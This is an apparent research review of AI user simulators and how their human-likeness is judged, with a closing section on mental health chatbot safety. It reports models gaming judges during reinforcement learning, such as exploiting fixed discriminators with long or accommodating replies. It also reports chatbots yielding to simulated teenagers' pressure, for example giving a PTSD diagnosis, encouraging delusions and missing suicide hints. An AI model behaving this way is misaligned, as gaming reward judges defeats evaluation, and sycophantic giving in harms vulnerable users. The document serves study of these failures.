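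Naous and colleagues note that non-native speakers in the Middle East often phrase requests differently from native speakers in the United States. If the detector were biased against non-native speakers, a simulator that imitated them accurately might lose points. A developer who chose the simulator with the highest score would then test assistants on imitations of native speakers, and would be more likely to miss problems that affect everyone else. Researchers could check for this bias by using the same detector to compare simulated users from each group with real users from that group.

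The choice of human data matters even with a perfectly fair detector. WildChat and PRISM both contain conversations between people and chatbots, but UserLM-8b predicted PRISM's messages considerably less accurately. The people in Zhou and colleagues' study lived in the United States, 89% of them spoke mainly English, and they were playing customers rather than solving their own problems. A real traveller who has missed a flight may be much less patient. Any of these groups can serve as a human standard, but a simulator that matches one may not match the others.

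### How much two real users differ

A simulator's score is easier to interpret if researchers know how a second real user would have scored. *MirrorBench*, a benchmark by Hathidara and colleagues, includes what they call a human–human control, but it compares each human conversation with itself, so it cannot show how much two people normally differ. The control can reveal whether an LLM judge prefers whichever conversation comes first, since a judge without that preference should pick each of two identical conversations half the time.

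This also undermines one of the benchmark's formulas. Hathidara and colleagues propose calibrating a simulator's win rate as

calibrated score = (win rate − simulator control) / (human control − simulator control),

with results limited to the range from 0 to 1. The simulator control compares a simulated conversation with itself, so both controls should be close to 0.5 and the denominator close to zero. If the human control is 0.51 and the simulator control 0.50, a win rate of 0.45 becomes 0 and a win rate of 0.52 becomes 1. The calibrated score then depends mostly on noise. The uncalibrated win rates, which the benchmark also reports, are safer to use.

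Their vocabulary measures handle human variation better because they compare each simulator's result with the average and spread among real users. The results often differed from the judge's assessments. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, rated Claude Sonnet 4 among the most human-like simulators, but on one collection of search conversations the simulator's vocabulary was more varied than real users'.

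In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) used a more informative baseline, matching each real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. They then compared 24 simulators with the real users on coding and writing tasks, using 5,000 WildChat conversations for each.

Their method compares users' behaviour rather than their wording. A language model describes how the user makes requests, responds to the assistant, gives background information and so on. Software sorts these descriptions into 500 clusters, and the researchers compare how often descriptions of real and simulated users fall into each one. They summarise the difference as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same.

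The divergence between two sets of real users was 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The best simulator on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246, about nine times the human baseline. On writing, UserLM-8b was best at 0.411, about twenty times the baseline, despite the advantage of training data that overlapped with the test data. Gemini rarely reproduced the terse, businesslike manner of many real users, and was too friendly and grateful.

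A simple classifier given only the descriptions could separate real from simulated users with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator and task. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text, all the simulators seemed close to real users. They attribute this similarity to overlap in subject matter and vocabulary.

The real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen model, which could inflate the gap because people may behave differently with different assistants. The human baseline does not correct for this, because both sets of real users had talked to ChatGPT. Gul and colleagues found that a discriminator could separate real from simulated conversations perfectly if it saw the assistant's messages, so they showed it only the user's messages, though these still depend on what the assistant says.

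### Sounding like a customer and behaving like one

TRACER-7B did better than UserLM-8b at passing for human, although with different judges and a narrower task. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained it on mobile-app conversations between customers and merchants who want their contact details. Annotators saw a real and a simulated conversation with the same customer profile and had to pick the real one. They were right in 49.5% of 500 sampled sessions. With one judgement per session, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 54%, which is good evidence that these annotators could do little better than guess. When the simulated conversations came from general-purpose models, they were right more than 98% of the time.

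TRACER-7B was trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate real customers' messages, then practised whole conversations, with rewards for matching how a real customer's interest rose or fell and where it ended up. Before the second stage, annotators already identified its conversations with only 61.8% accuracy, but its simulated customers left contact details in just 12% of conversations, compared with 51% for real customers. After the second stage, the rate was close to 51%.

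The earlier version of the simulator would have been almost useless for estimating how many customers a merchant's chatbot would win over, but a developer who looked only at the annotators' results would have thought it respectable and the later version slightly better. Its simulated customers gave their details far too rarely. Real customers also often leave without giving theirs, so each conversation could still look realistic. The fault is visible only across many conversations, and the annotators judged one pair at a time.

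Chen and colleagues also compared the simulator with human behaviour more directly. People played customers in 100 situations with seven assistants, and ranking the assistants by the share of customers they won over gave almost the same order as with TRACER (a rank correlation of 0.955). The comparison covered only seven assistants, and the people were playing a role, but it should still be more relevant than the 49.5% to anyone who wants to use TRACER to choose between assistants.

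In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared the 9-billion-parameter version of MIMESIS, a simulator from a team led by Meta, with other models on several benchmarks. The rankings depended on the aspect measured. In a test of fidelity to real conversations, MIMESIS scored 99.4 for keeping to the user's persona and GPT-5.5 scored 99.3. Scores for pacing and the flow of information differed much more: MIMESIS scored 91 on both, while Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the other models overall, scored about 70. In a broader benchmark, MIMESIS led on conversation, but Claude Opus 5 was better at role play and GPT-5.5 at simulating social situations.

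Phan and colleagues also tried to model what users leave unsaid. They trained MIMESIS partly on conversations whose users had reported their private thoughts. The most common difficult behaviour in these conversations was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. A detector cannot check for this in a single message, because the unstated standard matters only when the user reacts to an answer.

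### Do realistic users predict results with real people?

Naous and colleagues used UserLM-8b to simulate users asking GPT-4o for help with mathematics and programming problems. GPT-4o scored 57.4%, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user. They consider the lower score a more realistic estimate because real users are also harder to help than a cooperative model.

This is plausible, but the drop could have other causes. UserLM-8b often added requirements that weren't in the task, such as a particular function name or a ban on certain built-in commands. It also left out more necessary information than the GPT-4o user did. An assistant can fail because a request is realistically vague, or because the simulator left out something a real user would have mentioned. Gul and colleagues later found that UserLM-8b conveyed 64% of its tasks' requirements on average, while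 real users conveyed 96%. A lower score is therefore not necessarily a more accurate estimate of how the assistant performs with real users, and the 2025 experiment had no real users to compare with.

Zhou and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people in customer service tasks. They recruited 451 people to work through 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent changes flights or handles returns for a customer. They then had 31 simulators play the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

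As simulated users, most general-purpose models made the agent look better than it did with people, as Naous and colleagues had suspected. The four simulators trained to imitate people, including UserLM-8b, made it look worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following role instructions rather than to greater realism. UserLM-8b, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

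To score the simulators, they compared the average simulated customer with the average person on features such as politeness, message length and expressions of doubt. If a feature has the value S for the simulator and H for people,

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(S, H) / (S + H).

For example, people were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a similarity of about 48. An overall index combines these results with the agent's success rates and the ratings that both people and simulators gave the agent after each conversation. The table compares GPT-4o and UserLM-8b on Pangram's score and these measures. In the last three rows, the human column shows how well one group of participants matched another.

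| Measure | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's 2025 score | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Similarity in communication style | 31.5 | 30.8 | 87.4 |
| Overall index | 71.2 | 62.0 | 92.7 |
| Average error in the agent's success rate, in percentage points | 9.6 | 14.0 | 8.1 |

For the last row, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and measured the gap between the agent's success with simulated customers and its success with people at each level. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, which Pangram had identified as AI almost every time, than for UserLM-8b, although the difference is small relative to the variation between groups of participants. The two simulators were about equally far from people in communication style, the aspect closest to what a detector is supposed to measure. In this setting, Pangram's score was therefore a poor guide to which simulator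 would behave more like a human customer.

UserLM-8b was trained on conversations in which people asked a chatbot for help, with only a vague summary of what each person wanted. A simulated customer in τ-bench instead has detailed instructions, with names, order numbers and conditions to remember. UserLM-8b might be better at simulating someone who asks for help with an essay, and its result on writing tasks in the study by Mehri and colleagues supports this.

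The ranking of another simulator, HumanLM-opinion, varied even more across these tests, each of which defined "human-like" differently. It was among the best of the 24 on coding in that study, but scored 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' index, well below UserLM-8b. Pangram-4 gave it an average of 0.1 out of 100. Its builders trained it to match people's opinions and goals, which may explain why it could behave somewhat like a user without sounding like one.

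Prompting can also make simulated users more like people in one respect but less like them in another. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt that asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

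Realistic conversations would not make a simulator a reliable judge of the agent. GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings for human-likeness than people did, and also higher ratings for willingness to use it again. The benchmark's automatic check was not a good substitute for people's opinions either. In 71% of the conversations it marked as failures, the person thought the agent had succeeded.

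Phan and colleagues found that the choice of simulator had an even larger effect on τ-bench, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 82% to 84% of tasks when leading commercial models played the customer, and in about 48% when a small Qwen model with no special training did. With purpose-built simulators, its success rate was within about 10 points of the rate they report for human customers, 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues had measured the same human figure with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused it, part of the gap between commercial simulators and people comes from the stronger agent. The difference of more than 30 points between simulators does not depend on the human figure, because the agent was the same throughout.

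Agents trained with MIMESIS as the user also did better than those trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of the nine other simulators that Phan and colleagues tried, so the benefit was not limited to one simulated user. People still might not notice an improvement, since all nine simulators could share the same faults. Mehri and colleagues found that many simulators behave much more like one another than like real users.

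For this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the agents' ranking changes when people replace the simulators, developers will know not to rely on the simulated results, even if the simulated users sound human.

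## Training agents until a judge cannot tell them from people

Once developers have a human-likeness score, they can train an agent to raise it. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the agent writes several replies to the same message, a judge scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Chatbots in 2017 learned from discriminators this way. Later experiments showed that a chatbot could get an excellent score with a string of swear words.

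Three systems from 2026 tried again with much stronger language models. HAL rewards a weighted list of conversational traits, Turing-RL gets its reward from an LLM judge, and UserLM-2.0 gets part of its reward from a discriminator that its developers kept retraining. All three teams were building simulators, such as practice patients and test users.

### Why the score can rise while the agent gets worse

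In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict the next line of everyday conversations. In one version, an LLM judge gave each reply up to one point for matching the meaning of the real line and up to one for including all its information. The average reward rose during training to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 when the model could reason before replying.

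Two annotators then compared the model's replies with the real lines without knowing which was which. The original model had won 36.5% of its comparisons, but the judge-trained versions won none. Their replies had become long and overly accommodating, with needless affirmations and irrelevant details that still satisfied the judge's criteria.

Gandhi and colleagues got better results by training the model to raise the log-probability it gave to the real line. Simple imitation of this kind won 47.25% of comparisons. They also found a way to use reasoning. If x is the conversation so far, y the real reply and z the model's reasoning, then

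log p(y | x) ≥ average over z of log p(y | x, z).

Training increased the right-hand side, so reasoning was rewarded only if it made the real reply more likely. This version won 49.75% of the time, but with 100 samples, the difference from simple imitation could easily be due to chance.

An agent trained to maximise a fixed judge's average score will tend to become less varied than people, even if the judge is good at recognising human replies. The score is highest when the agent always gives the reply that the judge scores highest, even if people seldom say it. Average log-probability does not favour this loss of variety, because it is highest when the model gives each reply exactly as often as people do.

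### HAL's sixteen traits

To build HAL's reward, Hasan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the paired transcripts from Jones and Bergen's Turing test and asked it which witness was human and why. Software sorted the 2,735 reasons into 53 clusters, which a language model condensed into 32 statements, such as "Uses lowercase texting style." GPT-5 then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each statement, and a logistic regression weighted the ratings to separate people from machines.

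Keeping only the 16 traits with the largest weights barely lowered the classifier's accuracy on the 557 games, from 77.5% to 77.1%, still far above the live judges' 54.6%. If A₁ to A₁₆ are a conversation's ratings and w₁ to w₁₆ the weights,

score = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w₁₆A₁₆ − 2.662

probability of being human = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

Brief, casual replies have by far the largest weight (1.37). Small typos have a weight of 0.71, and lower-case texting has a weight of 0.47. Nine of the 16 weights are negative, including those for idiomatic phrasing (−0.73), natural follow-up questions (−0.43) and playful humour (−0.31), although GPT-5 had listed all of these as signs of a person.

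Some of the negative weights may correct for overlap, since brief messages often contain slang too. Others may come from the particular machines in these games. For instance, Jones and Bergen used a persona prompt to tell models to use slang, so heavy use of it could well point to a machine. Hasan and colleagues say the weights are not a universal measure of human-likeness.

### The same score in medical conversations

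For their second test, Hasan and colleagues used cancer-communication dialogues from 73 conversations between doctors and actors playing patients, and 73 in which GPT-3.5-turbo played the patient. The score usually ranked the human conversations above the machine ones, with an AUROC of 0.907.

However, the average score was −1.66 for the human patients and −4.68 for the AI ones. The formula converts these scores to about a 16% and a 1% probability of being human. The obvious cut-off of 50% would classify a typical human patient as a machine.

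Probabilities can be badly wrong even when AUROC is high, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting 3 from every score would not change the AUROC. Here the constant of −2.662 and the weights came from informal online chat, and people talk differently to a doctor. The judge is told to rate irrelevant traits 3, and a conversation rated 3 on all 16 traits gets a score of −1.39, or a 20% chance of being human.

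Hasan and colleagues give emojis as an example of a trait that medical conversations lack. But emojis have a negative weight, so leaving them out raises the score. The low human scores are more likely due to the absence of typing errors and lower-case texting.

The ranking may also be less impressive than it looks. GPT-3.5-turbo was an old model by 2026, and its turns averaged 25 words compared with 20 for the actors, which matters because brevity has the largest weight. Only 13 actors played the patients in the 73 human conversations, so those conversations were not fully independent.

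### What HAL's training changed

HAL's training method only needs scores that rank conversations correctly, because the constant cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. Hasan and colleagues wrote 1,800 patient personas and had eight language models generate 12,600 medical conversations, which GPT-5 then scored. For each persona, the researchers paired conversations with clearly different scores, yielding 7,175 pairs. They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred text in each pair and less likely to produce the other.

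They trained seven models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The score improved for all of them, with no clear relationship between model size and improvement.

Sixty-nine participants played doctors, chatted with two simulated patients side by side and rated which one seemed more human. Win rates included partial credit for a "likely" verdict and half credit for a tie. In 326 comparisons, the trained version of Qwen2.5-14B had a win rate of 61.8%, compared with 53.6% for the original version and 34.3% for GPT-4o-mini.

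These figures are not comparable with Turing test results. Every patient was a machine, so the 61.8% win rate does not measure how often the trained model would pass for a real patient. The evidence that training helped is also fairly weak, because, judging by the counts, only 108 comparisons were between the trained and original versions, and Hasan and colleagues give no margin of error.

An interpretable reward makes side effects easier to find. In Qwen2.5-14B, brevity changed more than any other trait. The model's ratings also became less varied on several traits, including brevity, follow-up questions and how directly it answered questions about itself, and more varied on a few, including slang.

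This narrowing could make the agent easier to detect even if each conversation looks more human. Suppose 60% of real patients answer briefly and a trained simulator always does. The total variation distance between them is then at least 0.4, so a judge who had learned this pattern could be right 70% of the time. Medical students using the simulator would also get no practice with patients who ramble.

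Hasan and colleagues tested the trained agents on two benchmarks of emotional intelligence and found no systematic decline. They did not test whether the simulated patients still described their symptoms accurately or reacted sensibly to a doctor's mistakes, which would matter more for training doctors.

### Turing-RL and the problem of seeming too human

Turing-RL, the method in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, tries to imitate a particular person. The simulator, based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, sees some of the person's earlier messages and a summary of their style, then writes their next message. An LLM judge with 397 billion parameters compares this message with the real one. It gives a score s from 1, if the real message is definitely the human one, to 7, if the simulated one is. A score of 4 means that the judge cannot tell. The reward is

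reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

In one training example, the real user tended to write in lower case and leave out question marks. After a chatbot explained rain, the user asked whether rain was safe to drink, while the simulator asked what the water cycle was. The judge found the simulator's question sensible but too neatly written for this user, and gave it a 3. The reward was therefore (3 − 1)/6, or 0.33.

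The formula caps the score at 5 because a simulator can learn to seem more human than the real person, as the developers saw in early experiments. A reply that a judge greatly prefers to the real one may exaggerate the person's habits. With the cap, scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67, so the simulator gains nothing by scoring above 5.

Even with the cap, training still favours replies that look slightly more human than the real ones, because a reply that the judge cannot tell apart from a real one earns only 0.5. A cap of 4 would have removed this incentive. The developers also penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the real one, which blocked another easy way to exploit the judge.

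Each of the 360 human participants judged replies for ten users. For each user, they read earlier messages and chose between a real reply and a simulated one. The table gives the simulators' win rates with 95% intervals. Each rate is based on 600 judgements.

| Training method | Chats with an AI assistant | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% (43–55%) | 41% (37–46%) |
| Imitation, then a reward for similarity to the real reply | 50% (45–56%) | 52% (47–57%) |
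| Imitation, then Turing-RL | 57% (52–62%) | 50% (45–55%) |

In the chats, Turing-RL did significantly better than both alternatives, which its developers count as a success. But a perfect simulator would score 50%, and imitation alone had already reached 49%. Turing-RL raised the win rate above 50%, as the persona prompt did for GPT-4.5 in Jones and Bergen's test. The capped reward may have contributed, since it is higher for a narrow win than for a tie.

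Turing-RL could still be the closer imitation, because the participants may have missed faults in the simpler simulator. The case for training is clearer on Reddit, where it raised the win rate from 41% to 50%. However, Turing-RL and the similarity reward did not differ significantly there.

### Human judges and LLM judges on the same replies

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, rated Turing-RL's replies the most human-like in both settings. People did not confirm Turing-RL's lead on Reddit, so either Sonnet detected differences that they missed or it shared some of the training judge's biases.

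The researchers compared Sonnet's judgements with people's on 50 users from each setting, using the majority vote of about six people per user. Sonnet recognised the real replies at least as accurately as people did in most conditions, and the two were about equally accurate on Turing-RL's chats. People probably found the Reddit discussions harder because there was more to read. They spent an average of 73 seconds on each Reddit judgement and 51 on each chat judgement.

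This comparison somewhat favours Sonnet, because the researchers left out the cases in which it could not decide, whereas people always had to choose. Sonnet was a different model from the training judge but used the same criteria, so if those criteria missed something important, both judges could have missed it.

Sonnet also scored how much of the real reply's content each simulated reply contained. Turing-RL did about as well as the simulator trained for similarity, but on chats both scored only around 5 out of 100. The scoring was strict, and a person could have said many other things at the same point. Still, a simulator that people mistake for a particular user more than half the time may seldom say what that user said. This is another example of Pagan and colleagues' finding that passing for a person and matching what that person said are largely separate abilities.

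The developers warn that a simulator trained on someone's earlier messages is well suited to impersonating that person. They used public data or research data collected with consent, and they recommend watermarks and detectors as safeguards.

### Retraining the discriminator

Gul and colleagues developed UserLM-2.0 to simulate chatbot users who sound natural but also communicate everything the task requires. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate users' messages in WildChat, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

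reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts writing the assistant's part, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's requirements that the simulator mentions. The simulator sees only a vague description of the task, so it cannot score well on coverage just by paraphrasing its instructions. Termination adds 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation once it has mentioned every requirement and subtracts 0.2 if it ends too early.

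Naturalness is 1 if a discriminator gives the user's messages at least a 50% chance of being real, and 0 otherwise. When Gul and colleagues kept the same discriminator throughout training, the simulator learned to exploit it within 75 steps. Its messages became much longer and its conversations shorter. They therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps, taking half of its examples from the latest conversations and half from earlier ones, so that it would still detect earlier exploits.

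A short calculation shows why retraining helps. If people give a certain reply with probability H and the simulator gives it with probability M, an ideal discriminator trained on equal numbers of each gives the reply a probability of being real of

H / (H + M).

Suppose people and the simulator both give a particular reply 2% of the time. The discriminator then assigns it a 0.5 probability of being human, and the simulator earns the reward. If the simulator starts giving this reply 18% of the time, a retrained discriminator will lower the probability to 0.1 and the reward will disappear, but a fixed discriminator will keep rewarding the reply.

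The comparison of rewards is the most useful part of the study. A conversation passed if any of the three judges (Pangram-4, the general discriminator trained on many simulators, or the specialist for that simulator) scored it at least 0.5. The last two columns give average scores out of 100.

| Naturalness reward | Pass rate | Pangram-4 | Specialist discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 71.8% | 59.2 | 9.4 |
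| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 10.1 | 0.8 |
| LLM judge rating conversations from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 13.1 | 1.0 |
| LLM judge choosing between real and simulated conversations | 24.5% | 23.1 | 1.0 |
| No naturalness reward | 42.0% | 34.4 | 6.6 |
| Starting model, before reinforcement learning | 68.2% | 50.7 | 25.3 |

Rewarding the simulator for naturalness with a fixed discriminator or an LLM judge made it less natural than using no naturalness reward. Gul and colleagues conclude that optimising a flawed measure of naturalness can be worse than ignoring naturalness.

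They also take the result as evidence against using LLM judges for this purpose. That conclusion seems too broad, because Turing-RL trained successfully with an LLM judge. Gul and colleagues' judge had 9 billion parameters, compared with 397 billion for Turing-RL's, and it identified the real conversation only 71% of the time on the examples they used to choose its prompt. They also didn't penalize length directly, and the simulators trained with LLM judges ended up averaging as many as 400 words per message. Gandhi and colleagues' unsuccessful judge was smaller still. A strong judge with safeguards could plausibly work where a weak one fails, but no one has yet tested these differences separately.

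### The pass rule hides some failures

A conversation passes much more easily if it has to convince only one of three judges. If each judge independently accepted 30% of a simulator's conversations, about 66% would pass. In practice, judges' verdicts overlap, so the effect is usually smaller. Gul and colleagues had some reason to use this lenient rule, because individual judges also reject some real conversations, and under the rule every real conversation passed.

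But the rule hides how much the judges' scores for UserLM-2.0 differed. The specialist's scores averaged 9.4, so at most 19% of the conversations can have reached 50 with that judge. If a conversation had to reach 50 with all three judges, the pass rate could not have exceeded 19%.

In one variant, Gul and colleagues kept the retrained discriminator but removed the rewards for coverage and termination. This version averaged 78.8 on Pangram, not far below the 85.1 of real users, and its overall pass rate of 81.2% was the highest of any simulator in the study. But a discriminator trained specifically to recognise it gave it an average of 2.7. A developer who relied on Pangram or the pass rate would have chosen a simulator that this discriminator could identify almost every time.

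The same disagreement appears when UserLM-2.0 is compared with its starting model. Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate from 68.2% to 71.8% and the Pangram score from 50.7 to 59.2, but the specialist's score fell from 25.3 to 9.4 and the general discriminator's from 50.7 to 36.1. Real users averaged 96.4 on the specialist's score. These averages suggest that a judge could recognise the starting model at least roughly 86% of the time and UserLM-2.0 at least roughly 93%.

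Gul and colleagues say that training preserved the starting model's naturalness, which is true of the pass rate but not of the strictest test. Retraining the discriminator did not make the simulator indistinguishable from people. It may have prevented the severe exploitation seen with a fixed discriminator, while the rewards for completing the task still pushed the simulator away from real users' style.

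### A case in which detection fell almost to chance

A similar method had a better result in mental health. In *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) simulated users of Ash, Slingshot AI's support chatbot. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on as many as 160,000 real sessions, then refined it in three rounds, each with a new discriminator. Discriminator accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly random.

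Their discriminator updated its estimate p of the probability that a session was real after each of the user's messages. The reward for message t was the change in the log-odds,

reward = log(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)) − log(pₜ₋₁ / (1 − pₜ₋₁)).

If one message lowers p from 0.5 to 0.2, for example, its reward is −1.39. The researchers generated eight alternatives to the messages with the highest and lowest rewards. They trained the simulator on pairs of these alternatives, one that made the session look more real and one that made it look less real. Because they compiled the pairs once per round, the simulator could not keep searching for weaknesses in the same discriminator.

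Several differences could explain why this worked better than it did for UserLM-2.0. The simulator was much larger, and it received the user's profile and summaries of earlier sessions. It also had no separate reward for covering a list of requirements. However, six of the seven authors worked for Slingshot AI, and the result covers users of only one chatbot.

### Which safeguards helped

Retraining the discriminator has the strongest support, since Gul and colleagues compared it directly with keeping the discriminator fixed and found that retraining made the pass rate six times as high. Gao and colleagues used the same idea in 2021. But a developer cannot treat the last discriminator used in training as an independent test, because the simulator has just been trained to pass it. The specialist discriminators were more informative because Gul and colleagues trained them afterwards, on the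 finished simulators.

A new judge also needs to apply different criteria from the training judge. Sonnet was a different model from Turing-RL's training judge but applied the same criteria. Pangram was independent of UserLM-2.0's training but was too lenient to detect the main weaknesses.

Human evaluation revealed the most obvious failure, in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, and showed that Turing-RL's advantage on Reddit was uncertain. It is less useful for confirming that a simulator is realistic, because people often miss signs that a trained classifier can detect. UserLM-2.0 had no human evaluation, and neither Hasan and colleagues nor the Turing-RL researchers trained a new discriminator on their finished agents. Testing each system with both human judges and a newly trained discriminator would have made these three results easier to interpret.

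The other useful safeguard was to measure the simulator's task performance together with its naturalness. Gul and colleagues counted a conversation as valid only if it passed their naturalness test, covered at least 80% of the requirements, ended properly and met the basic quality standard. The variant with the highest pass rate, which would have looked best on that measure alone, produced valid conversations only 19.0% of the time, compared with 46.2% for UserLM-2.0 and 27.8% for its starting model.

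The right task measure depends on what the simulator is for. Zhu and colleagues wanted theirs to expose faults in a chatbot, such as invalidating responses and invented facts. Across different versions of the chatbot, they found a strong correlation between failure rates with simulated users and with real ones. Google Research's *ConvApparel* combines a discriminator's score with a test of how simulated users react to an unfamiliar situation. It trains a simulator only on conversations with a good shopping assistant, then has it talk to a bad one. A realistic simulated user should become more frustrated and less satisfied, as people did. A simulator that has only learned how customers usually write could fail this test while doing well with the discriminator.

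Even with retraining and joint measures, UserLM-2.0 fell well short of real users. It repeated information about as often as they did, but it used a median of 59 words per requirement, compared with their 34. The gap in validity also grew as tasks got harder. For tasks with one requirement, 91% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 88% for real users. For tasks with seven, the figures were 13% and 82%.

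## Mental health chatbots that sound like therapists and whether they are safe

The people who talk to mental health chatbots may be ill, in danger or very young. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that nearly one in five American teenagers and young adults use AI for mental health advice. Researchers have tested whether these chatbots can pass for therapists and whether they are safe, but usually in separate studies.

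### Replies that readers could barely tell from a therapist's

Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, wrote 18 vignettes, short scenes from couple therapy that call for a reply. They gave ChatGPT a similar scene as an example, in which one partner feels low and then feels misunderstood when the other advises them to "snap out of it". Thirteen experts, most of them clinical psychologists, each answered nine vignettes, knowing that they were competing with ChatGPT. The experts then voted for the best of their colleagues' replies. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, wrote several replies to each vignette, and the researchers chose the best.

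For each vignette, 830 American adults read either the therapist's reply or ChatGPT's, assigned at random. They recognised the therapists' replies 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2% of the time. With equal numbers of both, that is an accuracy of about 54%, slightly but reliably better than guessing. This accuracy is possible only if the total variation distance between the distributions of therapist and ChatGPT replies is at least 0.07.

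Accuracy averaged 69% on the easiest vignette and 41% on the hardest, where two-thirds of the people who read the therapist's reply attributed it to ChatGPT. The comparison used 36 texts, so a different selection could have changed the result noticeably. ChatGPT's replies were also nearly twice as long as the therapists', which a trained classifier could have used to tell them apart.

Participants also rated each reply on five seven-point items, such as whether it understood the speaker and whether a good therapist would say it. Total scores could range from 5 to 35, and ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.7 and the therapists' 26.1. Hatch and colleagues call this difference large, although it is only 1.6 points. They had also prompted ChatGPT to optimise almost the same qualities that participants later rated.

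Participants' beliefs about the author made a bigger difference. Replies averaged 29.5 points when participants thought a therapist had written them and 23.8 when they thought ChatGPT had. Hatch and colleagues suspect prejudice against machines. However, participants rated the replies before guessing who wrote them, so they may instead have attributed the replies they liked to a human.

Participants in the study judged one reply to an imaginary couple, and only 18% of them had ever been to couple therapy. The study did not test live conversation, responses to a client in crisis or effects on a couple's relationship. Hatch and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and warn that an AI therapist could harm a suicidal client if it failed to assess the risk. Press coverage was less careful, as in Fortune's *In a showdown of psychotherapists vs ChatGPT the latter wins* (2025).

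### Stigma, delusions and persistent teenagers

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) compared language models' behaviour with what good therapy requires. Models such as GPT-4o expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and responded inappropriately to some common and critical conditions, for example by encouraging delusional thinking. Moore and colleagues think this was probably due to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Larger and newer models had the same faults.

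A reply that goes along with a delusion can sound caring and attentive. If Hatch and colleagues' participants had read one without knowing that the belief was false, they might well have rated it highly for understanding the speaker. Readers need to know something about the client's illness to recognise the danger.

The models that Moore and colleagues tested are now old, but SAFE-Teen, from November 2026, found serious failures in much newer ones. Mock and colleagues tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges, with a language model playing a teenager aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about subjects such as self-harm, medication and attachment to the chatbot. A second model judged the chatbot on 22 safety criteria. Some forbid harmful actions, such as helping to hide self-harm, and others require helpful ones, such as asking about suicidal thoughts.

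Mock and colleagues ran many conversations up to a point, then copied them and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. If the chatbot refused to give a diagnosis, for example, the teenager accepted the refusal in one copy and put emotional pressure on the chatbot in another. The copies were identical up to that reply, so comparing them isolates the effect of the teenager's behaviour.

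The researchers also ran the scenarios with and without a prompt that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first. The table shows by how many percentage points the failure rate rose when the teenager pushed back.

| What the chatbot should not do | Rise without the prompt | Rise with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Help with substance misuse | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Diagnose a mental health condition | 11.8 | 9.9 |
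| Give personal medication advice | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Diagnose a physical condition | 7.3 | 4.5 |

Without the prompt, more than 80% of the chatbots showed the rises of 10 to 12 points in the first three rows. In one conversation, a 16-year-old described nightmares about an aunt who used to hit them and asked whether they had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Claude Sonnet 5.5 first explained that nobody could diagnose this from a chat. After the teenager complained several times that it was avoiding the question and sending them away, it apologised and eventually said that PTSD or something very close to it was likely. Its replies were warm and attentive throughout, and any one of them, read alone, might have seemed to come from a good therapist.

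The overall failure rate was 43.3% without the prompt and 24.9% with it. Mock and colleagues counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any version of a scenario, so these rates are higher than they would be for a typical conversation. But on one of the most important criteria, responding properly when teenagers hinted at suicide without mentioning it, chatbots failed in 52% of cases both with and without the prompt.

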